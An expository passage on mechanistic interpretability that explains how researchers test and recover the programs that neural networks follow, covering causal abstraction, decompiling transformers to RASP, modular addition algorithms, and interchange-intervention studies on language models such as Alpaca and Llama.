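A variable is worth splitting if its inputs fall into groups that are interchangeable within each group but not between groups, and some property distinguishes the groups. That property is a candidate for a new variable. Before searching for it, researchers should check that the necessary information is available at the proposed location. The new variable belongs in the program only if swapping its value on its own changes the output as the program predicts. This test should count only trials in which the output should change.

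A program should merge two variables if the network uses only a combination of them. In the counting task, if swaps can change the difference between Demo Count and Resp Count but can't change either count separately, the evidence supports a single Count variable. This result may depend on which alignment maps are permitted, so researchers should choose the maps first. The program should also merge two values of a variable if exchanging them leaves the network's behaviour unchanged across many different base inputs. Correct answers without interventions are not enough to justify a merge, as the network that finds the larger of two numbers shows.

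Researchers should restrict the claim to some inputs if the failures are concentrated in cases recognisable before a swap, such as questions about the middle of a list, and no additional variable removes the failures. They should state the condition before testing it on fresh inputs, and report the share of inputs and the share of pairs it covers. If another program works for the excluded inputs, they should combine the two programs and say which swaps between them remain untested.

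A program has enough detail when adding another distinction would not change any prediction that an experiment could check. If a use of the program depends on rare failures, the program needs rules that predict them, even if those rules hardly raise the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

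## Recovering a program from the network instead of guessing it

Every test so far starts with a program that somebody wrote, so it can only find the best program on the researcher's list. A researcher who hadn't thought of the positional shortcut in the counting task, for example, would have tested only sums and running counts. For some networks, researchers may not be able to make a list at all. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) gives the example of a network that predicts how proteins fold, a process people don't understand well enough to propose its steps. Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed can improve a hand-written program, but it still needs one to start from. The alternative is to work out the program from the network's weights and activations.

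### A programming language shaped like a transformer

This requires a language in which a transformer's operations are easy to write down. Weiss and colleagues designed one in 2021, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Its main operations correspond to the parts of a transformer:

- *Select* determines which earlier positions each position looks at, as attention does.
- *Aggregate* combines the values at the selected positions into one value.
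- *Element-wise* operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as a transformer's feedforward layers do.

RASP has no loops, so a program can't update a count token by token as Up-Down does. It can express the idea behind Context Distributed in two lines, which apply once the network has read the trigger token:

```
Share ← aggregate(all tokens so far)
next  ← end if Share of demonstration tokens = Share of response tokens,
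        otherwise a response token
```

When the sequence contains a start marker, 3 demonstration tokens, the trigger and 1 response, demonstration tokens make up 3/6 of it and responses make up 1/6, so the program gives another response. Once there are 3 responses, both shares are 3/8 and the program stops.

Lindner and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Because the network's true program is known, researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. Several groups have recovered RASP programs from Tracr's networks. Sun and Toneva also used RASP to build their 600 networks for detecting permutations.

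Testing a method on compiled networks can reveal that it gives wrong answers, but it can't show which programs training produces. A method that works on compiled networks may still fail on trained ones, because the compiler builds each step into the weights separately, while nothing in training requires the steps to be separate.

### Turning a trained transformer into a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from ordinary trained transformers to programs. (These are not the Huang and colleagues who studied prices in other currencies.) Its version of RASP, called Decompiled RASP or D-RASP, has an aggregate operation that takes a weighted average using the same formula as a transformer's attention.

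Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole transformer as a program. At each position, a transformer keeps a vector to which every layer adds its output. They split this sum back into its terms and make each term a variable. The program starts with two variables, one for the token and one for its position. Attention compares two positions by multiplying their vectors, so the comparison splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A variable for tokens has one entry per symbol in the vocabulary, however many neurons the network has, so a reader can see what each entry means.

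A network with one layer and one attention head becomes a program of 13 lines. The program grows quickly with depth, because every new layer can combine all the variables before it. With four heads per layer, a one-layer network becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

The rewriting is exact only if the network meets a condition on layer normalisation, an operation that rescales each vector before the next computation. For a vector *x* with mean *x̄* and variance σ², it computes

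γ(*x* − *x̄*) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant. The variance depends on all the terms in the vector at once, so the sum no longer splits. Huang and colleagues assume that they can replace the division with multiplication by a constant, which gives γ′(*x* − *x̄*) + β, without noticeably changing the network's outputs. This works if the variance is about the same for every input. They cite earlier work in which language models, after some further training, performed almost as well with this simpler operation.

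The second step shortens the program. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original network's. A closed connection passes on a constant instead of its usual value. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first remove whole groups of lines, then split up only the groups that remain.

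They then try to replace the learned matrices and functions with simple ready-made ones. For example, a matrix that makes each position attend to the previous one becomes `k == q-1`. If nothing in their library fits, they work out what the learned part does from its inputs and outputs.

They choose the shortest program that agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as agreement only if the two match at every scored position. If a sequence has 50 scored tokens and errors are independent, 90% agreement on whole sequences requires about 99.8% agreement on single tokens.

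### What the recovered programs look like

One of the tasks was to decide which symbols may come next in a string of brackets, where *a* opens a bracket, *b* closes one, and at most four may be open at once. The recovered program averages all the tokens so far and applies one function to the result. Huang and colleagues had no ready-made replacement for this function, but its behaviour on sample inputs followed a clear rule:

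```
Share ← aggregate(all tokens so far)
allow a    if Share of a − Share of b < 4 × Share of the start marker
allow b    if Share of a > Share of b
allow end  if Share of a = Share of b
```

After the start marker and *a a b*, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for *a* and 1/4 for *b*. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share is the unit for counting. The share of *a* exceeds the share of *b* by one unit, which means one bracket is open, so the program allows *a* and *b* but not the end. This is the same approach as Context Distributed, and Huang and colleagues found it without proposing it first.

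Another program copies a list in which no item repeats, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. It first labels each position with the token before it. To continue after 14, it finds the position labelled 14 and outputs the token there, 23. Researchers had already predicted this program and found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

Other results would have been harder to guess. Two networks yielded different programs for copying lists in which items can repeat but pairs of neighbouring items cannot. One program builds a table of three-token sequences, while the other uses only selection and aggregation. In the bracket task, networks trained with limits of two and twelve open brackets weighted *a* and *b* unequally in the average and then needed a more complicated rule to compensate.

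### Which networks yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with up to four layers, on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). Training inputs had at most about 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. Earlier work had suggested that transformers handle inputs longer than those they were trained on for tasks that have a short RASP program, so Huang and colleagues expected to recover programs only from networks that handled the longer inputs.

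| Type of task | Tasks where a network handled longer inputs | Programs recovered for these | Tasks where none did | Programs recovered for these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The main results for the algorithmic tasks cover 31 networks, some of them snapshots saved during training. The 13 networks with at least 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, and only those, passed the test for recovering a program. The programs could also be very short. For finding the most frequent symbol, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to three lines.

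The pattern was less neat when they trained ten networks from different random starting weights for each of the eight tasks. They recovered programs from 56 of the 80 networks, and 56 also handled longer inputs, but the two groups were not identical. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, they recovered programs from two networks, although none of the ten handled longer inputs. On copying with unrepeated pairs, all ten handled longer inputs, but they recovered programs from only seven.

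A failure to recover a program doesn't show that the network lacks one. For five of the formal languages, the network was perfect at every length, but the method failed because it couldn't simplify layer normalisation. One of these languages has the short rule that a string of 0s, 1s and 2s must end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s.

Some failures also come from trying to match the network's mistakes. Huang and colleagues studied six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of training length but poor on longer ones, and tried to match their behaviour on the shorter inputs alone. This worked for three of them. The other three networks' computation was too complex to simplify, even on inputs they answered correctly.

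### Agreement in outputs and agreement under intervention

The 90% rule compares only outputs, and all three counting programs meet it. A recovered program has more support than a guess with the same score, because each line comes from a particular route through the network, and the network still works when the other routes carry constants. This shows that the routes in the program are sufficient, but the intact network may also use others.

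Suppose a network finds the most frequent symbol with two attention heads that each compute the share of every symbol, and it adds their results. Pruning can remove one head without changing any answer, which leaves a program with a single variable for the shares. An interchange intervention on the original network can detect the missing head. If the base input is *a a a b* and the source input is *a b b*, the intervention replaces the base's shares with the source's at the head the program kept. The program predicts that the answer will change to *b*, but the network still answers *a* because the other head still uses the base's shares, and the summed shares are 13/12 for *a* and 11/12 for *b*.

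| | Score for *a* | Score for *b* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program after the swap | 0.33 | 0.67 | *b* |
| Network after the swap | 0.33 + 0.75 = 1.08 | 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.92 | *a* |

The program agrees with the network on every ordinary input but wrongly predicts the result of the swap. Refitting can cause a similar problem, because a replacement function may give the right outputs by a different calculation.

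A swap test would therefore be a natural next step for recovered programs, and it should be harder to pass by accident than the tests with learned maps. The translation already specifies where each variable is, so the experimenter doesn't have to train an alignment map, which might produce a match even if the program is wrong. Huang and colleagues pruned their programs on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so agreement at those lengths doesn't test whether a program extrapolates. The swap test should also use longer inputs, or another kind of input not used in the pruning.

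### Modular addition

The best-known attempt to read an algorithm from a trained network's weights concerns modular addition. The network receives *a* and *b* and must output the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by *n*. When *n* is 12, this is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered transformers trained on this task and found that they used trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, representing *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/*n* for some whole number *k*, the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) gives the identity involved:

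cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

On the clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Researchers later named this method the Clock algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues described a rival to the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The Clock multiplies its inputs, which the usual parts of a network don't do easily. The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. The average of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway between them. The network then doubles the angle from 210 to 420 degrees, which again points to 2 o'clock.

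The two algorithms differ in how strongly they support the right answer. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the Pizza gives each possible answer *c* the score

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

while the Clock's score lacks the first factor. For 9 and 5, this factor is 0.5. For 8 and 2, which are opposite each other on the clock face, the average is the centre of the circle and the factor is 0, so every answer gets the same score. Trained networks use several frequencies, and a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be on another.

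Zhong and colleagues concluded that transformers with ordinary, learned attention can follow the Clock algorithm, and those with fixed, uniform attention can follow the Pizza algorithm. This suggested that small design changes could lead networks to quite different algorithms. However, the researchers confirmed the angle-doubling step only by listing the feedforward layer's outputs for all inputs, which doesn't explain how the layer doubles the angle.

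Later work contradicts the division into two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues found that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. With *n* = 59 and a frequency of 15, for example, the spacing is 59/15, or about 4. Combining several groups leaves one answer.

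In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied each of these groups as a whole. They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group's first-layer neurons, and the points formed the same filled disc, as expected for a Pizza. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

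Their evidence concerns the first layer, where a typical neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. The products in the trigonometric identity can still appear later in the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* examines networks that output an image of the sum. In these networks, attention supplies the separate waves and the feedforward layer contains their products. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies why such waves emerge and finds that a neuron's random starting weights determine its final frequency.

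These networks do place numbers on circles, but the Clock and the Pizza are no longer good evidence that different kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues started from trained networks rather than a list of guesses, but they still concluded that there were two algorithms, and later researchers found only one.

### Testing whether two networks share a program

Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two networks follow the same program without knowing what that program is. If the networks pass, a researcher could study the smaller one and apply the explanation to the larger one.

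The test, called Congruity, has three steps.

1. For each network, make variants by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity means how well a linear function can predict one set of activations from the other.
3. Repeat this many times in both directions. If *s* is the average number of wins for the network's own variant, out of two comparisons per round, the score is 1 − |*s* − 1|.

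If the two networks follow the same program, a network's own variant should win about half the time, so *s* and the score are both 1. If the variant always wins, *s* is 2 and the score is 0.

On the hand-built permutation networks, pairs with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting program and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore also reflects how similar two different programs are.

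Sun and Toneva also tested GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different mechanisms for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores fit the earlier findings, but models in one family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their programs differed.

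The test requires the researcher to already know which parts of each network don't matter for the task. Its mathematical guarantees hold only if a linear comparison captures the relevant differences between activations, and they are weaker for very abstract programs, because many dissimilar networks can follow the same program.

### Discovering variables without a candidate program

Saulus and colleagues go further and try to learn the variables themselves. They assume that groups of neurons influence each other through a few hidden factors. For example, 100 early neurons could influence 100 later ones through 10,000 direct connections, but if all the influence passes through three factors, only 600 connections are needed, 300 into the factors and 300 out. The factors are candidates for the program's variables.

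Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this structure, the model made up of its factors is a causal abstraction of the system. To make the factors unique, they assume that each has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds into only that factor and at least one that receives input from only that factor. Other neurons can belong to several factors, so this is less strict than constructive abstraction, where groups cannot overlap. Even with anchors, the data cannot determine a factor's scale, so one network's count could appear as 1, 2, 3 or as 10, 20, 30.

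They first tested the method on artificial systems with known factors. When at least one of the two steps, from neurons to factors and from factors to neurons, was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. When both were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, as expected, because the theory then allows any reversible distortion of the recovered values.

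They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the number is divisible by 2 and by 3. They gave the method the activations of all 96 hidden neurons and had it find three factors. On a measure that allows for curved relationships, the factors matched the expected concepts with an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. One factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on the measure that allows for curved relationships. Saulus and colleagues say this may mean the networks solve the task in another way, perhaps with a rule of thumb that works only up to a million.

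The researcher still has to fix the number of factors in advance and then recognise what each one represents. Saulus and colleagues identified the factors by comparing them with concepts they already had in mind. They have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes the network's answer as the learned model predicts. Until someone does, the 0.80 for divisibility by 2 is the same kind of evidence as a successful probe.

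## Programs tested inside pretrained language models

A researcher can train several networks to count, hold back some quantities from training, and discard any network that makes mistakes. None of this is possible with a pretrained language model, which learned to predict all kinds of text before anyone gave it the task.

That training did not require the model to learn a single procedure for each task, so it may use different procedures for different inputs, or several at once. A variable could also be in many more places. A prompt of 80 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 2,560 hidden states, and rewording the prompt moves the relevant token. *MIB* therefore lets researchers define a location by its role, such as the letter of the correct option. The model also gets some inputs wrong, which usually lowers the IIA of a program that is always right. If researchers remove those inputs,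 the program describes only the model's successes.

### A price range in Alpaca

Before Wu and colleagues tested programs on Alpaca in 2023, researchers had used such methods only on small models trained for specific tasks. The study is still a clear example of how to compare rival programs, though Alpaca is small and old by today's standards. The researchers gave Alpaca a price range and a price, and instructed it to answer "yes" if the price was within the range and "no" otherwise. Prices went from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. The ranges were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on ranges of other widths.

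Wu and colleagues wrote four programs that solve the task:

- The lower-bound program stores whether the price is above the lower bound, and checks the upper bound at the end.
- The two-bound program stores the result of each comparison separately.
- The midpoint program stores the middle of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of it.
- The range program stores both bounds and compares the price with them at the end.

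Suppose the base has a range of 3.00 to 8.00 and a price of 2.00, and the source has a range of 4.00 to 8.00 and a price of 9.00. The answer to both is "no". In the lower-bound program, the source's variable is true because 9.00 is above 4.00. Putting it into the base changes the answer to "yes", since 2.00 is below the base's upper bound. In the midpoint program, the swap changes the midpoint from 5.50 to 6.00, and in the range program it changes the range to 4.00 to 8.00. The price of 2.00 is still outside the range in both programs, so both still predict "no".

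The two-bound program reached a best IIA of 0.86, close to the lower-bound program's 0.90. These scores are compatible because the two-bound program contains the lower-bound program's variable and adds another. The midpoint and range programs reached only 0.70 and 0.72, even though their floor was higher.

Wu and colleagues searched seven layers at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The two comparisons were clearest in layer 10, a token or two after the price. Scores dropped at the next four tokens and rose again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that the model makes the comparisons soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces the answer.

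They then changed the prompts without retraining the alignment map.

| Program | Prompts | Task accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bound | Original | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Two-bound | Unrelated text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Two-bound | "True" and "False" as the answers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Lower-bound | Range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49, used to train a new map | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lower-bound | Range changed to 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

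The last row is the most informative because a subspace that only recorded whether the price exceeded 5.49 would have failed on the second range. A price of 4.00, for example, is below the first range's lower bound but above the second's. With "True" and "False", the map stopped working only in the top layers at the last token, probably because the subspace there had partly encoded the words "yes" and "no".

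Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca succeeds at the task by following a simple algorithm with two true-or-false variables. They describe its performance as almost perfect, which overstates its 85% accuracy. The algorithm doesn't explain the model's errors or how it compares two decimal numbers, which is arguably the hardest part of the task.

### Pointers in a story about beliefs

A pointer is a value that tells a program where to find another value, much as a page number in an index tells a reader where to find a passage. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested a program built from pointers. Their tests used short stories like this one:

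Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer. Then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

The prompt also says that characters know only about what they did themselves or could observe. In simplified form, the program is:

```
number the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance
for each drink:  address ← (number of its character,
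                            number of its container)
question:        pointer ← (number of the character asked about,
                            number of the container asked about)
first lookup:    Drink Number ← number of the drink whose address
                                equals the pointer
second lookup:   answer ← the drink with that number
```

Bob, the bottle and the beer are each number 1 of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each number 2. The question about Carla and the cup gives the pointer (2, 2), which matches the address stored with the coffee. Drink Number is therefore 2, and the second lookup returns "coffee". Asking what Bob believes the cup contains gives (1, 2), which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown", although the published pseudocode has no line for this case.

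Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce such a roundabout procedure because the story comes before the question. While the model processes the story, nothing in its input shows which drink will matter, but it can label everything and use the labels once the question arrives. They call each lookup a lookback, because attention at a later token retrieves information stored at an earlier one.

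### Swapping a pointer, an address and an answer

To test for Drink Number, Prakash and colleagues used source stories that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. For example, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water, and the question is still about Carla and the cup. The correct answer in this source story is tea, which is drink number 1.

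| What the experimenter copies to the base's last token | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Coffee |
| The source's Drink Number, 1 | Beer |
| The source's answer | Tea |

In Llama-3-70B, swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the base run. Swaps from layer 56 on changed it to tea in all 80 trials. The beer result is the stronger evidence for a pointer because beer is not the answer in either run, so copying a finished answer could not have produced it. Both results also held when the researchers swapped only a subspace at the last token.

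To find the addresses, they used a source with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the base's activations at "beer" and "coffee" with the source's activations at the same words. The words stay the same, but "beer" now has the address (2, 2) and the drink number 2. The program therefore predicts "beer" for the question about Carla and the cup. The model's answers agreed best with this prediction at layers 33 to 38.

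A third experiment tested whether the pointer and the address are copies of the same numbers. If they are, exchanging the numbers at the characters' and containers' own tokens should change both copies together, so the lookup should still find "coffee". If the activations at the drinks are also held fixed, only the pointer changes, to (1, 1), and the answer should be "beer". At layers 20 to 34, the answer changed as predicted when the drinks' activations were fixed, and mostly stayed the same when they were free to change.

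These experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly. Each had 80 trials, a small sample. If the true success rate were 96%, all 80 trials would still succeed about 4% of the time.

### When one character can see the other

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer to what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that a further lookup connects this added sentence to the later question. They swapped activations between stories with and without visibility. Swapping those of the visibility sentence produced the predicted answer at layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer tokens did so from layer 31 on. At the layers in between, neither swap was enough alone, but swapping both sets of tokens together worked.

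They explain this gap by saying that a swap on one side changes only the pointer or only the address, so the two no longer match. But the same gap could appear if information moved from the sentence to the question gradually over several layers. They also don't know exactly what the lookup retrieves, though the results when they blocked attention to earlier sentences suggested that it is the number of the character being observed.

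They repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, with similar results. On those two models they swapped only whole hidden states, because searching for subspaces took too much computation. They also tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models could answer questions about these stories when no character saw another, but none did so consistently when one did. They examined only Qwen2.5-14B further, on the stories where no character saw another, and their experiments supported the same program.

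Stories from BigToM, an existing test of belief reasoning, gave similar results in Llama-3-70B at roughly the same layers, but the subspaces that held the pointer differed considerably from those in the restaurant stories. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the necessary swaps.

### Finding an item in a long list

Numbering the items works well for lists of two or three, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models need more than this for longer lists. They compared the positional, lexical and reflexive programs from the earlier example (Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim) on lists of up to 20 clauses. To do this, they swapped the whole hidden state at the last token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

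As in the ten-sentence task, the positional program worked mainly near the start and end of the list. In the middle of a 20-clause list, the model gave the item at the source's position only about 20% of the time. Many of its other answers came from nearby positions, so the model seems to represent middle positions only roughly.

The lexical and reflexive programs accounted for many of the remaining answers. Which one mattered more depended on what the question was about. In a clause such as "John performed rock music on the piano", a question about the piano mostly led to lexical retrieval, which uses the words in the question to find the right clause. A question about John led to reflexive retrieval, which uses a pointer to the answer itself. Both contributed when the question was about the music. This fits the architecture, because attention gives the model no access to later words. When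 the model processes "John", it can't yet use "piano", so it can't store that word alongside "John" for later use.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished a pointer from a finished answer by using a source whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the base list. A copied answer would make the model output "cod", but a copied pointer to "cod" would have nothing to match in the base list. The model did not output "cod" after a swap at the usual layer but did after a swap one layer later, so the usual layer held a pointer and the next layer held the answer.

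### Combining the three programs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the programs by giving the item at each place *i* in the list a score:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos 𝒩(*i* | *i*_P, σ(*i*_P)²) + *w*_lex[*i*_L] · 1{*i* = *i*_L} + *w*_ref[*i*_R] · 1{*i* = *i*_R}

Here *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive programs select after a swap. The first term is a bell curve centred on *i*_P, with a width σ that depends on the position. The other two terms add weight only at *i*_L and *i*_R, respectively. In the example with Ann and Tim, jam is at the peak of the bell curve, ale gets the lexical weight and pie gets the reflexive weight. The scores determine each item's probability.

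For lists of 20 clauses, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted them to the results of swaps in Gemma-2-2B and tested the formula on held-out combinations of places. The next table shows how closely its predictions match the model's probabilities, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

| Program | Question about the first item in a clause | Middle item | Last item |
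|---|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Combined, without lexical retrieval | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Combined, without reflexive retrieval | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Approximate position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the average score rises from 0.44 for exact position to 0.95 for the combined program. Much of this gain comes from making the position approximate, which alone raises the average to about 0.76. But the model does seem to use both lexical and reflexive retrieval, since removing lexical retrieval from the combined program clearly lowers the score for questions about last items, and removing reflexive retrieval clearly lowers it for questions about first items.

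The 0.95 is a similarity between probabilities, not an IIA. The researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of places and counted only the items in the list as possible answers. The combined program therefore predicts the average result for a combination of places well, but the score doesn't show how often it would predict a single answer correctly.

The same overall pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For two of those models, the researchers checked all ten of their tasks, and the pattern also held when they varied the wording of the clauses. The pattern changed when they inserted long stretches of unrelated text. With about 10,000 extra tokens, lexical retrieval had less effect, and positions in the first half of the list, except the first, became almost useless. The three kinds of retrieval still appeared,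 but weights fitted to short prompts would not describe the longer prompts accurately.

### What the benchmark measures

Each of these studies used its own tasks and swaps, which makes their scores hard to compare. The benchmark *MIB* gives every researcher the same models, programs and pairs of inputs. In its part on causal variables, a researcher submits a location and a way of re-expressing the hidden state there, and the benchmark measures IIA for most tasks. *MIB* uses only inputs that the model answers correctly. The largest of its four models has 8 billion weights.

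Its variables include the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question and the carry in two-digit addition, both of which Muratore and Mathis also studied. They also include the letter of the correct option, which the program looks up from the position. The table compares DAS with selecting individual neurons and selecting features from a sparse autoencoder. It gives the IIA at the best layer for addition and for school science questions from the easier part of the ARC dataset.

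| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option | Gemma-2 2B | 88% | 80% | 70% |
| Position of the correct option | Llama-3.1 8B | 84% | 82% | 67% |
| Letter of the correct option | Gemma-2 2B | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| Letter of the correct option | Llama-3.1 8B | 99% | 100% | 94% |
| Carry | Gemma-2 2B | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 65% | 58% | 55% |

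Overall, DAS did best, and autoencoder features were no better than neurons. The high scores for the letter are weak evidence for the program, because the letter is the answer. The position is more informative, since swapping it should produce whichever letter the base input has at that position.

The carry scores are harder to interpret. The models may not add the way people do on paper, or they may have a carry variable that these methods failed to find. Ranking methods by how well they locate a variable requires assuming that the variable exists, and there is little evidence that the models have a carry variable.

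*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the part on finding important components, but only one team, with two methods, entered the part on causal variables. That team improved on earlier scores by re-expressing the hidden state in low-dimensional and non-linear ways. Non-linear maps can reach 100% even on random networks, so their higher scores would need to be compared with scores on such networks before they counted as evidence about the models.

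### Selected models and unexplained steps

Of these studies, the one on beliefs used the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, and the most complex program, which has two lookups and a possible third for visibility. But its stories are only a few sentences long, and the answer is usually a single word. The other studies also tested short answers to prompts with a fixed structure. None of the studies tested a program for how a model writes a long answer or works through a problem in text.

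The researchers also selected models that were good at the task. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on their stories and studied the three that exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without visibility. Their program may not describe how the other 12 models answer, or why the three selected models sometimes fail. Wu and colleagues examined failures too. Their two-bound program had fairly high IIA on inputs that Alpaca got wrong, which suggests that the model often makes the same comparisons on these inputs but loses the right answer later.

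Each program also leaves some of the hardest work unexplained. For the benchmark's science questions, the program looks up the position of the correct option in a table that covers every question. An IIA of 88% is therefore evidence of how the model turns a position into a letter, but not of how it identifies the correct option. The belief program likewise starts with characters and containers already numbered, and doesn't explain how the model recognises them in a sentence.

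The studies also differ in what carried over to new inputs. In Alpaca, the same subspace worked for new price ranges and new answer words, so a researcher could reuse it to control the model on those inputs. In the belief study, the program seemed to hold for BigToM, but the subspaces were different, so a researcher would have to search for them again. For long lists, the same three kinds of retrieval remained, but their relative importance changed with the amount of text. To predict a model's answers on such prompts, a researcher would have to measure their relative importance again or find a rule for how it changes with length.
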